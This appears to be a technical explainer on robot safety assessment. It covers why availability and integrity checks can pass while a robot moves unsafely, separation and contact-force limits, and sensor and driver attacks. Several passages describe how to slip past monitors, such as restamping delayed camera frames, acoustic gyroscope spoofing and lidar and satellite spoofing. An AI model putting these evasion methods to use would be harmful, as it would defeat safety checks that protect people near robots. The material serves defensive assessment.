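# Why a hacked robot can appear to work normally while it moves unsafely

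## What a robot's health checks show and what safe behaviour requires

A robot measures its surroundings, works out what to do and moves, in a loop that usually repeats many times a second. Cameras, joint encoders (which measure the angle of each joint) and other sensors produce data. Software interprets the data, for instance by locating a person or a box in an image, and a planner or an AI model chooses the next movement. A controller converts that choice into electrical signals for the motors. After the arm or the wheels have moved, the sensors measure the changed scene and the loop starts again.

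In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues describe four levels of control in a factory robot. The highest holds the task that a person has set. The levels below it turn the task into paths and the paths into exact trajectories, and the lowest, the servo level, reads position, speed and torque and drives the motors. The servo level compares a joint's measured angle with its target angle and drives the motor until the two match. If the measurement reads five degrees too high, the joint stops five degrees short of the target, even though no part has broken down and the controller has worked correctly. The controller records an error of zero because the false measurement matches the target.

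Engineers distinguish between availability, integrity and behavioural safety. Availability means that a component is running and responding on time. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data, software or settings without authority. Behavioural safety means that the robot's actual motion stays within limits that protect the people and things around it. A robot can have one of these properties without another. For example, if its software crashes with the brakes on, the robot is unavailable but probably harmless. It can also hit a child even though nobody has tampered with its software, if its designers tested it only around adults.

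An attacker can make a robot move unsafely through a cyber compromise, which is unauthorised control over some of the robot's software, data, settings or communications. A manipulated input, which is data or a physical signal deliberately changed to alter what the robot does, can have the same effect and may not require a break-in.

### What the common checks test

Most of a robot's health indicators are availability checks. A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals. If the messages stop, the receiver treats the component as failed. Heartbeats catch crashed programs, dead computers and cut cables. A watchdog timer is a countdown that working software must keep resetting. If the software hangs, the countdown runs out and triggers a restart or a stop. An external watchdog can react even when the system it guards has stopped responding, according to the documentation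 for CentOS, a Linux operating system.

Other checks concern timing. A frame-rate monitor counts the images arriving each second and catches a stalled camera or an overloaded link. A message deadline catches similar faults in any stream of data. In ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, the *Quality of Service settings* define the deadline as the longest expected gap between messages and the "lifespan" as the age beyond which the software silently discards a message. Developers have to switch these checks on, because the durations are unspecified by default and the communication software usually treats an unspecified duration as infinite.

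*ROS QoS* (Burek, 2019), the design article for these settings, explains that a message meets a developer's deadline once it reaches the communication layer, whether or not the robot's application receives it in time. The article also reproduces the underlying messaging standard's advice on "liveliness", the ROS 2 version of a heartbeat. According to that advice, the automatic setting suits applications that only need to detect the failure of a whole process. It does not detect faulty logic inside a process, so a person-detector that returns "nobody there" for every image would still count as alive.

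A self-test finds broken hardware by running a fixed routine at start-up or at intervals, such as writing a pattern to memory and reading it back. The designer chooses the test inputs in advance, so a pass does not show how the component will handle the inputs it receives later.

Checksums come closer to examining content. The sender computes a short number from the data and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. In *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) model the damage as bits that flip from 0 to 1 or back. An error goes undetected when the damaged data and the attached number still match. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled message passes by luck roughly once in 4.3 billion tries. But the guarantees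 hold only if errors on the line are roughly random and independent. Someone who rewrites the message and recomputes the number passes every time. A cryptographic signature prevents this because forging one requires a secret key. However, it authenticates the sender without showing that the data is true, so a camera that signs its images will also sign an image of a misleading scene.

### Why every check can pass while the motion is unsafe

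Take a mobile robot that must stay at least half a metre from people. The controller has no access to the true distance, which we can call *d*. It works with an estimate, *d*ₑ, calculated from where the software places the robot and where it places the person. If those two positions are wrong by *a* and *b*, geometry guarantees only that

*d* ≥ *d*ₑ − *a* − *b*.

If the controller holds the estimated distance at one metre and the combined error is 20 centimetres, the true distance cannot fall below 80 centimetres, and the robot is safe. If an attacker then shifts the person's apparent position by 70 centimetres, the true distance can fall to 30 centimetres while the controller still computes one metre. The images still arrive at the usual rate, the heartbeats continue, the checksums match and the motors follow their commands accurately. Safety here depends on *a* and *b*, which none of these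 checks measure.

The same argument applies to other robots. Each health check compares the activity of one component, or one link between components, with what is expected locally. Whether the robot behaves safely depends on how its motion relates to its surroundings, and the same local activity can occur whether or not a person is in its path. Adding more checks of the same kind therefore does not help. Nancy Leveson, whose books on accidents shaped this part of engineering, calls safety "a system property, not a component property" in a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014). The danger can also arise without an attacker. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) notes that components that have not failed can still cause accidents by interacting in unsafe ways.

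Availability checks are still needed. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers half a metre during a half-second camera freeze, and a frame-rate monitor is a simple way to detect the freeze. Some monitors also compare the robot's measured movement with a prediction, which can reveal some false data, within limits that depend on how the monitors are tuned.

### Where the false element can enter

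An assessor has to separate four cases, because the part of the robot that remains trustworthy differs in each.

An attacker can give a robot false input without altering its software, by changing the scene, the signal reaching a sensor or the data leaving the sensor. The robot then responds correctly to false information. If the change is physical, inspecting every program and setting on the robot will reveal nothing wrong.

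An altered model or setting leaves the sensor data accurate but corrupts how the robot uses it. Quarta and colleagues, working on an ABB industrial arm, halved one setting that governs how strongly the first joint corrects its position. The tip of the arm then strayed from its programmed straight line by less than two millimetres, which is harmless to a bystander but can be enough to ruin the workpiece, depending on the job. Altered calibration data is worse, because the controller then miscalculates a joint's position error and the joint can move erratically. The researchers did not test this for fear of wrecking the arm, but a technician who operated it confirmed that the altered files would be destructive. The controller supervised speed and position, but that supervision ran on the computer the researchers had already taken over, and they judged it easy to bypass. An altered AI model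 can also corrupt the robot's actions while loading normally and producing movements at the normal rate.

An attacker can alter a robot's commands by replacing the stored program or changing a command on its way to the motors. The robot's perception and settings remain sound, but the lower levels of its control system carry out the wrong movement precisely. The motion closely matches the altered command, so a monitor that compares the two shows nothing wrong.

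A false report to the operator can be dangerous even when the robot moves exactly as programmed. Quarta and colleagues changed the text on the arm's hand-held control unit so that it showed the motors off and the robot in manual mode, when in fact the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. Anyone who trusted the display could have walked up to a machine that was free to move. An emergency stop wired directly to the motors would still work, but the researchers expected a misled operator to react too slowly to a quick, unexpected movement.

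These experiments used one robot in a laboratory, and the manufacturer has fixed most of the software flaws behind them. The same kind of problem can occur in other machines, because a display, a settings file and a motor controller can each work as designed but together endanger someone. An attacker can also combine these attacks, for example by altering a command and then hiding the result from the operator.

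### What functional safety engineering leaves out

Industry already has a discipline, called functional safety, for machines that can hurt people. The official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs" (Electropedia, *functional safety*, 2013). The main general standard is IEC 61508. In its introductory guide to that standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by five millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within one second. This is a requirement on behaviour, and it applies to the whole chain from switch to brake. The guide adds that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment. Functional safety therefore requires more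 than a heartbeat signal, which shows only that a component is running.

The guide's list of possible causes of dangerous failure includes wrong specifications, random hardware failures, software errors, human error, electromagnetic interference and disturbed power supplies. But according to the guide, the standard does not cover precautions to stop unauthorised people from compromising a system's safety.

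Engineers can calculate the risk of random failures from their rates. If two sensors fail independently, each about once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about one in 100 million. An attacker who controls the computer that both sensors feed can falsify both at once, so the calculation no longer applies. Functional safety allows for failures with a common cause, such as the loss of a power supply that two sensors share. But it would be a coincidence if the power supply failed just as someone stepped in front of the robot, whereas an attacker can wait for that moment. *Programming Satan's Computer*, an essay on cryptographic protocols by Anderson and Needham, compares the designer's task to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

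An attacker can get around a good check by changing data it doesn't cover. One prepayment electricity system protected the number of units encoded on a customer's token but not the tariff code. People could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

In 2017, Quarta and colleagues found that none of the industrial robot standards they examined explicitly accounted for cyber threats. The machinery standard IEC 62061 now contains a reference to security requirements. Voting on a third edition of the first part of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Its scope includes security in the hazard and risk analysis, but the series otherwise has no binding requirements of its own for malevolent action and refers readers to separate security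 standards (IEC, 2026). A functional safety certificate is therefore good evidence that a robot is protected against faults, but it is weak evidence of protection against attackers unless it comes with a security assessment of the same safety functions.

### Gray failure, and where the comparison stops

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest earlier account of a system that its monitor reports as healthy but that is broken for its users. The paper draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one kind of incident, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost its network connection, for example through a driver bug. Its heartbeats still reached the monitoring system because they travelled over a local channel inside the physical host instead of the broken network. The monitor recorded the machine as healthy, and no repair began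 until a customer complained.

Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as a state in which at least one application using a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. They call the mismatch "differential observability". Put the people around a robot in the place of the application, and their four combinations become these:

| | Motion within safe limits | Motion outside safe limits |
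|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports no fault** | Normal operation, or a fault still too small to matter | Dangerous motion with no alarm, so no automatic stop |
| **Monitor reports a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Recognised failure; the stop procedure runs |

*MeshHeal* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that remain available and return well-formed answers even though they have become worse at solving some tasks. A robot's vision model can fail in the same way. The remedies that Huang and colleagues propose also suit robots. They recommend that monitors track several health signals instead of a single heartbeat and pool observations outside the core system. They also recommend measuring something close to what users experience, and for a robot the closest thing to that is its motion.

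The comparison with Azure is limited because its faults were accidents. Gray failures tend to grow. A memory leak starts small, degrades the service and finally brings it down, and by then the monitor detects it too. An attacker can keep a deviation large enough to cause harm but too small to set off an alarm. The Azure heartbeats were also true, if uninformative, whereas an attacker can forge them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of AI agents, similarly distinguishes a monitor that lacks a signal from one that receives a counterfeit. A cloud customer can also complain about a lost connection before much harm is done, but the first thing anyone outside the system notices about a hacked robot may be an injury.

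In their slides, Huang and colleagues place gray failure between components that simply stop and "Byzantine" components, which may behave in any way. A deliberate attack belongs near the Byzantine end. Systems can tolerate Byzantine components by having several machines compute the same answer and outvote the bad ones, provided that fewer than a third are bad. But voting does not protect a robot from a manipulated scene, because if every copy of the software receives the same misleading image, they can all agree on the same wrong movement.

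## Setting measurable limits on the robot's motion

An assessor starts with a harm and works back to quantities that an instrument can measure. An assessor can't test the requirement "the arm must not hurt the packer" directly, but can test whether the arm stops before it touches a packer who walks towards it at up to 1.6 metres per second. The test involves measuring the arm's speed, its stopping time and the distance between the arm and the packer.

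Which quantity to limit depends on the type of harm. In *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) repeat a 1986 distinction between impact, in which the robot or its load hits someone, and trapping, in which the robot pins someone against a wall or a machine. Tools and loads add further hazards.

| Hazard | Quantity to measure | Example of a limit |
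|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone who walks up to it | Distance | The gap always exceeds what the arm needs to stop |
| The arm hits someone already within reach | Speed | At most 0.25 m/s while anyone is inside the cell |
| The arm presses a hand against a table | Contact force and pressure | Below the threshold for the hand |
| The tool leaves its path | Tool position | Tip within 5 mm of the programmed line |
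| The tool acts on the wrong thing | Identity of the object | The blade touches only items on an approved list |

The same arm needs different limits in different jobs. The introduction to ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robot applications, contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the tool or load is often more dangerous to people than the robot is. Tolerances also vary, and in surgery a deviation of even one millimetre may matter. An assessor therefore has to revisit the limits whenever the tool, load or task changes.

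### Finding the unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out which limits a robot needs. Many older methods trace an accident to a part that broke. STPA also covers unsafe interactions between working parts, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) applies it to a surgical robot, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with breast X-rays.

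For an arm that packs boxes beside a worker, the analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. One such state is the arm moving towards a worker who is within its stopping distance. Next they draw the control loops, showing who or what sends each command and what information comes back. A controller bases its commands on an internal model of the robot's current state. In the surgical robot, readings from the motor encoders update that model.

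The analysts then go through the commands one by one and ask when each would be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that a command becomes unsafe only in a particular context. "Move forward at one metre per second" is harmless when the cell is empty. For the command "stop", the four standard types of unsafe control action look like this:

- The controller sends no stop command when the worker comes too close.
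- It stops the arm at a moment when stopping is itself dangerous, for example while the arm is pinning the worker's hand.
- It sends the stop command too late.
- It ends the stop too soon, and the arm restarts while the worker is still there.

Each entry leads to something measurable. "Too close" requires a distance and "too late" requires a time.

Finally, the analysts look for causes. The controller may issue an unsafe command, for example because of false sensor data or an altered AI model. Or it may issue the right command and the motors do not carry it out, for example because someone changed the command on its way to them. The security extension of the method, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate causes to this step and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A stop command may arrive 0.2 seconds late because a processor is overloaded or because someone has tampered with the camera software. The worker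 needs the same protection in both cases, so the assessor can set the limit before knowing who might attack or how.

Security teams often start from the threats instead. *Impact of security on safety*, by Karachristou and Clark, lists about 50 threats to a robotic welding cell, from stolen logs to a drained battery. Such a list helps a team decide which ports to close and which files to protect, but it doesn't set limits on the robot's motion. The same guidance includes an accuracy requirement that movements be "within acceptable margins of error", but it doesn't specify the margins.

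*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that STPA-Sec leaves out security problems unrelated to safety, such as breaches of confidentiality, and gives analysts too little help in identifying information-security concepts. Gleirscher and colleagues add that the results of any structured analysis of this kind are only as good as the analyst. It makes sense to use STPA-Sec to set the limits and a threat list to find causes that a safety engineer might not think of.

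### The protective separation distance

For impacts, the best-developed limit comes from speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops early enough to be at rest before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives the distance that the robot must keep as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the terms:

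- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. For a constant walking speed v_h it equals v_h × (T_r + T_s), where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, or v_r × T_r at a constant robot speed v_r.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
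- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The formula is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, which absorbed most of the older specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and locates the separation formulas in Annex L. ISO labels that annex "normative", so anyone who claims to comply with the standard has to follow it. The 2025 edition also requires a cyber threat assessment and protection of the safety settings against unauthorised change.

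The standard covers workplaces with adult workers. It excludes medical robots, household robots and places open to the public, and it does not address the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile platform. An assessor of a hospital or home robot can use the same calculations but has to justify the values again for that setting. For example, a running child moves faster than the assumed 1.6 metres per second.

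That figure is the usual walking speed for S_h when the system does not measure the person's speed. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also applies it to sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) instead assumes 0.8 metres per second for a small workspace and a slow arm. With its other values, and if the arm brakes evenly, the required distance is about 0.35 metres, compared with about 0.53 metres at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The study also recorded how long the robot was closer to the person than the required distance, which is a useful test result because it measures actual violations instead of alarms.

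An engineer can also turn the formula round and calculate the highest permitted speed at each distance. If the robot brakes at a constant rate *a* and the measured distance is *d*, the limit is

v_max = √(v_h² + (*a*T_r)² + 2*a*(*d* − C)) − *a*T_r − v_h,

where C now stands for the whole fixed margin. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. With these values, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and at 0.56 from one metre away. At half a metre it must all but stop. If an attacker added half a metre to the measured distance, a robot that is really one metre from a person would move at 1.0 metre per second instead of 0.56.

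### How a hidden delay uses up the distance

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metres per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and it travels 0.15 metres while braking. The intrusion distance and the two uncertainties together add 0.16 metres.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
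|---|---|---|
| S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | braking distance | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | allowance | 0.16 m |
| **S** | | **1.05 m** |

The controller therefore orders a stop when the measured gap falls to 1.05 metres. Suppose it measures the gap directly from camera images, and an attacker has taken over the camera driver, the software that sends those images to the rest of the robot. The driver delays each image by 0.2 seconds, then delivers it with a fresh timestamp, so the images pass both the frame-rate monitor and the check on message age.

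In 0.2 seconds the person and the arm close the gap by 2.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 metres, so when the controller measures 1.05 metres, the true gap is 0.53 metres. Even without the allowance, they need 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres to avoid contact. If the arm slows at a constant rate and the person keeps walking, the arm hits the person about 0.2 seconds after the controller triggers the stop, while still moving at roughly 0.6 metres per second.

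The allowance is too small to cover such a delay. At 2.6 metres per second, using all 0.16 metres would cover only about 0.06 seconds, which is less than two frames from a camera that takes 30 a second. It would also leave nothing for the errors the allowance is meant to cover.

Some systems use the camera only to locate the person and read the arm's position from its joint encoders. The delay then hides only the person's movement of 0.32 metres, so the true gap is 0.73 metres, which is still 0.16 metres too short.

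A known delay would be much less dangerous. An engineer who knew about the extra 0.2 seconds would add it to the reaction time, and the required distance would rise to 1.57 metres. The robot would work more slowly but stop in time. An assessor therefore has to measure the age of the images, which is the time between light reaching the camera and the controller using the result. One way is to flash a lamp in the camera's view at a known instant and time how long the flash takes to appear in the data used to calculate distance. The lamp and the clock must be separate from the robot's software, since a compromised driver can write false timestamps.

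### Limits on contact force

Some jobs require people to touch the robot or work within its reach. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard it can be. Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the main text refers to it and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

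The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones, except for the skull, forehead and face, where the two limits are the same.

A force limit also implies a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the calculation, which treats the body part as a spring. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with at most a force *F* can absorb an energy of *F*²/2*k*. The energy of the collision is ½μ*v*², where *v* is the speed of approach and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part through 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h. Setting the two equal gives

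v_max = *F* / √(μ*k*).

With illustrative values of 200 newtons for the transient force limit, 40,000 newtons per metre for stiffness, 6 kilograms for the robot's effective mass and 3 kilograms for the body part, μ is 2 kilograms and the top speed is 0.71 metres per second. For clamping, the force limit is halved, which halves the top speed to 0.35 metres per second. But a trapped hand cannot recoil, so it may have to absorb all the energy of the moving arm. Using the robot's full 6 kilograms in place of μ lowers the top speed to 0.20 metres per second. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* makes the same comparison across the body and concludes that the ISO method may underestimate the risk of clamping.

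The calculation also relies on settings that an attacker could change. If someone enters too small a load, the software will calculate too small a mass and allow too high a speed. An assessor can catch this by having the robot press or strike a force gauge, because the gauge does not use the robot's settings. Such tests need special equipment, and Hartmann and colleagues expect them to lengthen commissioning. They also depend on an engineer's experience in choosing the worst points of contact. The tool's shape matters too, since a sharp edge can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) adds thresholds for shearing contact with hands and fingers, using pig tissue as a substitute for human tissue.

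### The price of looser limits

Limits that assume the worst case slow the robot down. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm in runs of 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movement. The arm completed 41 laps of its task under the standard separation rule. It completed 994 laps when the rule also used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot, although it strayed further from its path. This gives companies a strong reason to replace fixed assumptions with live measurements.

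Each replacement gives an attacker another measurement to falsify. Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest keeping a smaller distance from vehicles than from people and using thermal cameras to tell them apart. In their images, clothing weakened the heat signal from the parts of the body it covered. If such a system classified a person as a vehicle, the robot would keep only the smaller distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that engineers typically fix the robot's speed for the most restrictive collision possible at a workplace. The paper's framework instead uses AI models to locate people and lets the robot move faster when they are far enough away. The permitted speed then depends on the models' output, so the assessor has to test the models as part of the safety limit. A fixed speed is slower but gives an attacker fewer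 measurements to falsify, provided the attacker can't tamper with the mechanism that enforces it.

### When the robot acts on the wrong object

A robot can stay within every limit on distance, speed and force and still hurt someone. A household robot may move slowly and gently, and keep a proper distance from everyone, while fetching drain cleaner instead of lemonade. An industrial arm that hands over a hot bolt instead of a cold one could pass every test in the preceding sections. A manipulated label or an altered AI model could cause either mistake.

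Preventing such mistakes requires task-level rules, which state what the robot may do to which object and under what conditions, such as "never hand over anything hotter than 45 °C" or "cut only items on this list". Limits on distance, speed, force and tool position are geometric or physical, and apply regardless of the object.

Physical limits are fairly easy to specify. The separation formula needs about eight numbers, most of which an engineer can measure directly. Testing the stopping distance at three speeds, three loads and three arm extensions makes 27 combinations, or 270 runs if each is tested ten times. The results hold however the scene looks to the camera, because the braking distance depends on the arm's mass, speed and brakes. The main continuing drawback is lost productivity.

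Task-level rules take more work to write. A robot that handles 40 kinds of object and can do five things with each needs 200 decisions about what is allowed. If each object can be in three states, such as sealed, open or hot, the number rises to 600, and some answers will depend on who is in the room. Somebody also has to notice when a new object arrives that the rules do not cover.

Rules about specific objects are harder to check, because the robot must recognise the object before it can apply the rule. An assessor needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that a model picks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attempts. That result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an attacker can choose different ones, so the error rate under attack could be far higher. The rule checker also needs its own camera and model, or it will repeat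 the planner's mistakes.

For these reasons, task-level rules are worth turning into physical limits wherever possible. A temperature sensor in the gripper can block the handover of a hot bolt without having to identify the object. A scale can detect a bottle that is heavier than the one required for the task, but it cannot distinguish between two liquids of the same weight. A switch can cut power to a blade whenever the tip leaves the cutting tray, and the assessor can test it with a ruler and a stopwatch. The switch does not protect a hand inside the tray, so a guard or a separate sensor is needed there.

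## Tracing data from the sensors to the motors

Once the limits are set, the assessor must find out how false data could make the robot break them. A practical way is to pick one quantity that a limit depends on, such as the distance between a packing arm and the worker beside it, and follow it through the robot. Light from the worker reaches a camera, and the camera's driver sends the images to the rest of the software in messages. A perception model locates the worker, and the planner, controller and motor drive turn the result into movement. Encoders send back the joint angles, and a display shows the operator the robot's state.

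An attacker can inject false data at any of these links. A check can catch the false data only if it comes after the injection point and compares the data with something the attacker has not also changed.

| Link | Check that usually runs | What a pass proves | False content that can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical signal** | Often none; some receivers measure signal strength | A signal is present | A misleading scene, a tone that shakes a gyroscope, a counterfeit satellite signal |
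| **Sensor** | Self-test, range check | The electronics respond and the reading is possible | A plausible reading of something that did not happen |
| **Driver** | Frame-rate monitor, timestamp check | Data arrives at the usual rate with recent timestamps | Altered or delayed data with new timestamps |
| **Message** | Liveliness, deadline, checksum | A sender is active, messages are on time and the line has not damaged them | A rewritten message with a new checksum, or messages from an impostor |
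| **Perception** | Process heartbeat, output format check | The model is running and returns well-formed results | A person who is missing or in the wrong place |
| **Planner** | Time limit, collision check | The plan is on time and avoids every obstacle on the robot's map | A safe path through a false map, or a harmful task |
| **Controller** | Tracking error, speed and torque limits | The measured motion matches the command | A false command, carried out accurately |
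| **Motor drive** | Current and temperature limits, watchdog | The current is within electrical limits and the software is running | A command that changed after the last software check |
| **Joint encoder** | Range check, jump check | The reading is possible and changes smoothly | A constant offset, or a replay of old readings |
| **Operator display** | Connection heartbeat | The display is connected and refreshing | "Motors off" when they are on |

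To use the table on a real robot, an assessor would replace the general entries with the robot's own checks and add two columns. The first lists who and what can change the data at that link, including update services and maintenance laptops. The second names the next check between that link and the motors. If a row has no entry there, an altered value reaches the motors without another check. Marking the rows that share a computer also helps, because one break-in may affect all of them.

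### False readings from a working sensor

A sensor turns a physical effect into a number, and the number is the same whatever caused the effect. An attacker who can reach the sensor with sound, light or radio may therefore not need to tamper with the software.

The gyroscopes in drones and phones contain a tiny vibrating weight. When the device turns, the weight moves sideways, and the chip converts this movement into a rate of rotation. Sound near the weight's natural frequency can shake it in the same way. The vibration is much too fast to be mistaken for a real turn, but the chip reads the weight only at intervals. If the tone is 20,001 hertz and the chip takes 1,000 readings a second, the vibration completes 20 cycles and a thousandth of another between readings, so the readings trace a slow swing that repeats once a second. A drone could plausibly move like that, and the software cannot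 recover the original tone from the readings.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to make a drone follow the wrong target. The drone's camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. When the gyroscope registers a turn that did not happen, the gimbal compensates and the camera drifts off its target. The tracking software relies on objects moving smoothly from one frame to the next, so it can lose the real target and latch on to something nearby. In simulation, with two commercial gimbals and five tracking programs, the attack corrupted the tracking in 93.6% of trials. The tracker switched to the wrong object in 75.0% and lost its target in 18.6%. In physical trials against a commercial drone, on the bench and in flight, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time overall.

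For these rates, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has studied an identical gimbal and can observe the drone and both targets throughout. They considered only open spaces with no other objects nearby. The most reliable version of the attack also needs a small sound source fixed to the drone, which requires brief physical access, for example during servicing. Researchers were already using sound to disturb drones' gyroscopes in 2015, and the newer work adds control over what the drone does next.

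Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses to an object and back, has a similar weakness. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a false return that arrives ten nanoseconds before the real one makes the object appear 1.5 metres closer. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the first attacks of this kind added a few hundred false points to a scan. Later ones could falsify 99% of the points across an 83-degree view, about 7,000 points, or erase nearly all the genuine points across 80 degrees. Anyone standing in the erased part of the view would disappear from the scan. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes an attack whose false points are statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones in the finished scan, so examining the scan more closely may not reveal it.

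Many mobile robots also use lidar to work out where they are. The software matches each scan to earlier ones and infers how far the robot has moved. This works best in places with plenty of walls and corners, and earlier attacks succeeded mainly where there were few. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that overcomes this limit using a single laser device beside the route, without access to the vehicle's software. The device creates false points shaped like a wall or a corner and moves them back and forth. The matching software discards points that seem to have jumped too far between scans, so the attack keeps each movement below that threshold. In a real-world demonstration in a place with many such features, older methods had no effect on the estimated position, while the new one disrupted it.

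An attack counted as successful in these experiments if it caused an error in the estimated position, even without a crash. But even a small error can be dangerous. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres was enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. For a robot that must stay half a metre from people, an error of that size would use up more than half the distance. The researchers' own defence compares the lidar's estimate with readings from motion sensors that do not depend on the scene, and it detected the false positions with over 90% accuracy.

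Satellite navigation depends on very weak radio signals, which a stronger transmitter nearby can drown out or imitate. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) describes a laboratory simulation in which a smartphone completely lost the genuine signals at about ten metres from a jammer. When the jammer stopped and a second transmitter sent false signals, the phone locked on to those and followed a made-up path. It was hard to take over the phone without jamming it first. A brief loss of signal followed by a strong recovery is therefore worth investigating, although an ordinary availability check would probably record it as bad reception.

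A gradual takeover would avoid that gap. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes a test on a commercial communications unit of the kind fitted to connected vehicles, in which the false signals start in step with the genuine ones and slowly grow stronger until the receiver follows them. The paper also notes that a standard catalogue of attacks rates this one as potentially serious but highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment it requires. An assessor might reasonably give it low priority for a warehouse robot that never uses satellite signals and high priority for an outdoor delivery robot that relies on them.

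### Drivers and messages

Data from the sensor goes next to the driver, which is software and can be altered like any other. An altered driver can change the data before anything else in the robot receives it, or pass on old images with new timestamps. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes a test in which false values entered at this point. The researchers fed false positions directly into PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, instead of transmitting a radio signal. They changed the values in steps and waited for the autopilot's internal estimate to settle after each one. This let them shift the estimated latitude by 0.0003 degrees, or about 33 metres, every three seconds. The false positions kept arriving at the normal rate, so a timing check would not have detected them.

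The driver then sends its data to the rest of the software. In ROS 2, programs called nodes publish messages on named channels, or topics, and other nodes subscribe to those topics. A camera node might publish images on a topic that a person-detector subscribes to. ROS 2's deadline and liveliness settings for such a link don't check the data, though they are easy to mistake for settings that do.

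A camera that takes 30 images a second sends one about every 33 milliseconds. If the deadline allows a gap of at most 50 milliseconds, a single lost image leaves a gap of 67 milliseconds and triggers a warning. A false image that arrives on time triggers no warning. If a second node publishes on the same topic, its messages will usually meet the subscriber's deadline even if the real camera has stopped.

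The automatic liveliness setting checks only whether the process as a whole is running. The manual setting requires the node to publish a message or send an explicit signal within a set period, so it also detects a node that has hung inside a running process. An altered driver passes both checks because it is running. Liveliness can still help detect impostors, because a subscriber can see how many live publishers a topic has and notice, for example, a second publisher on a camera topic that should have only one.

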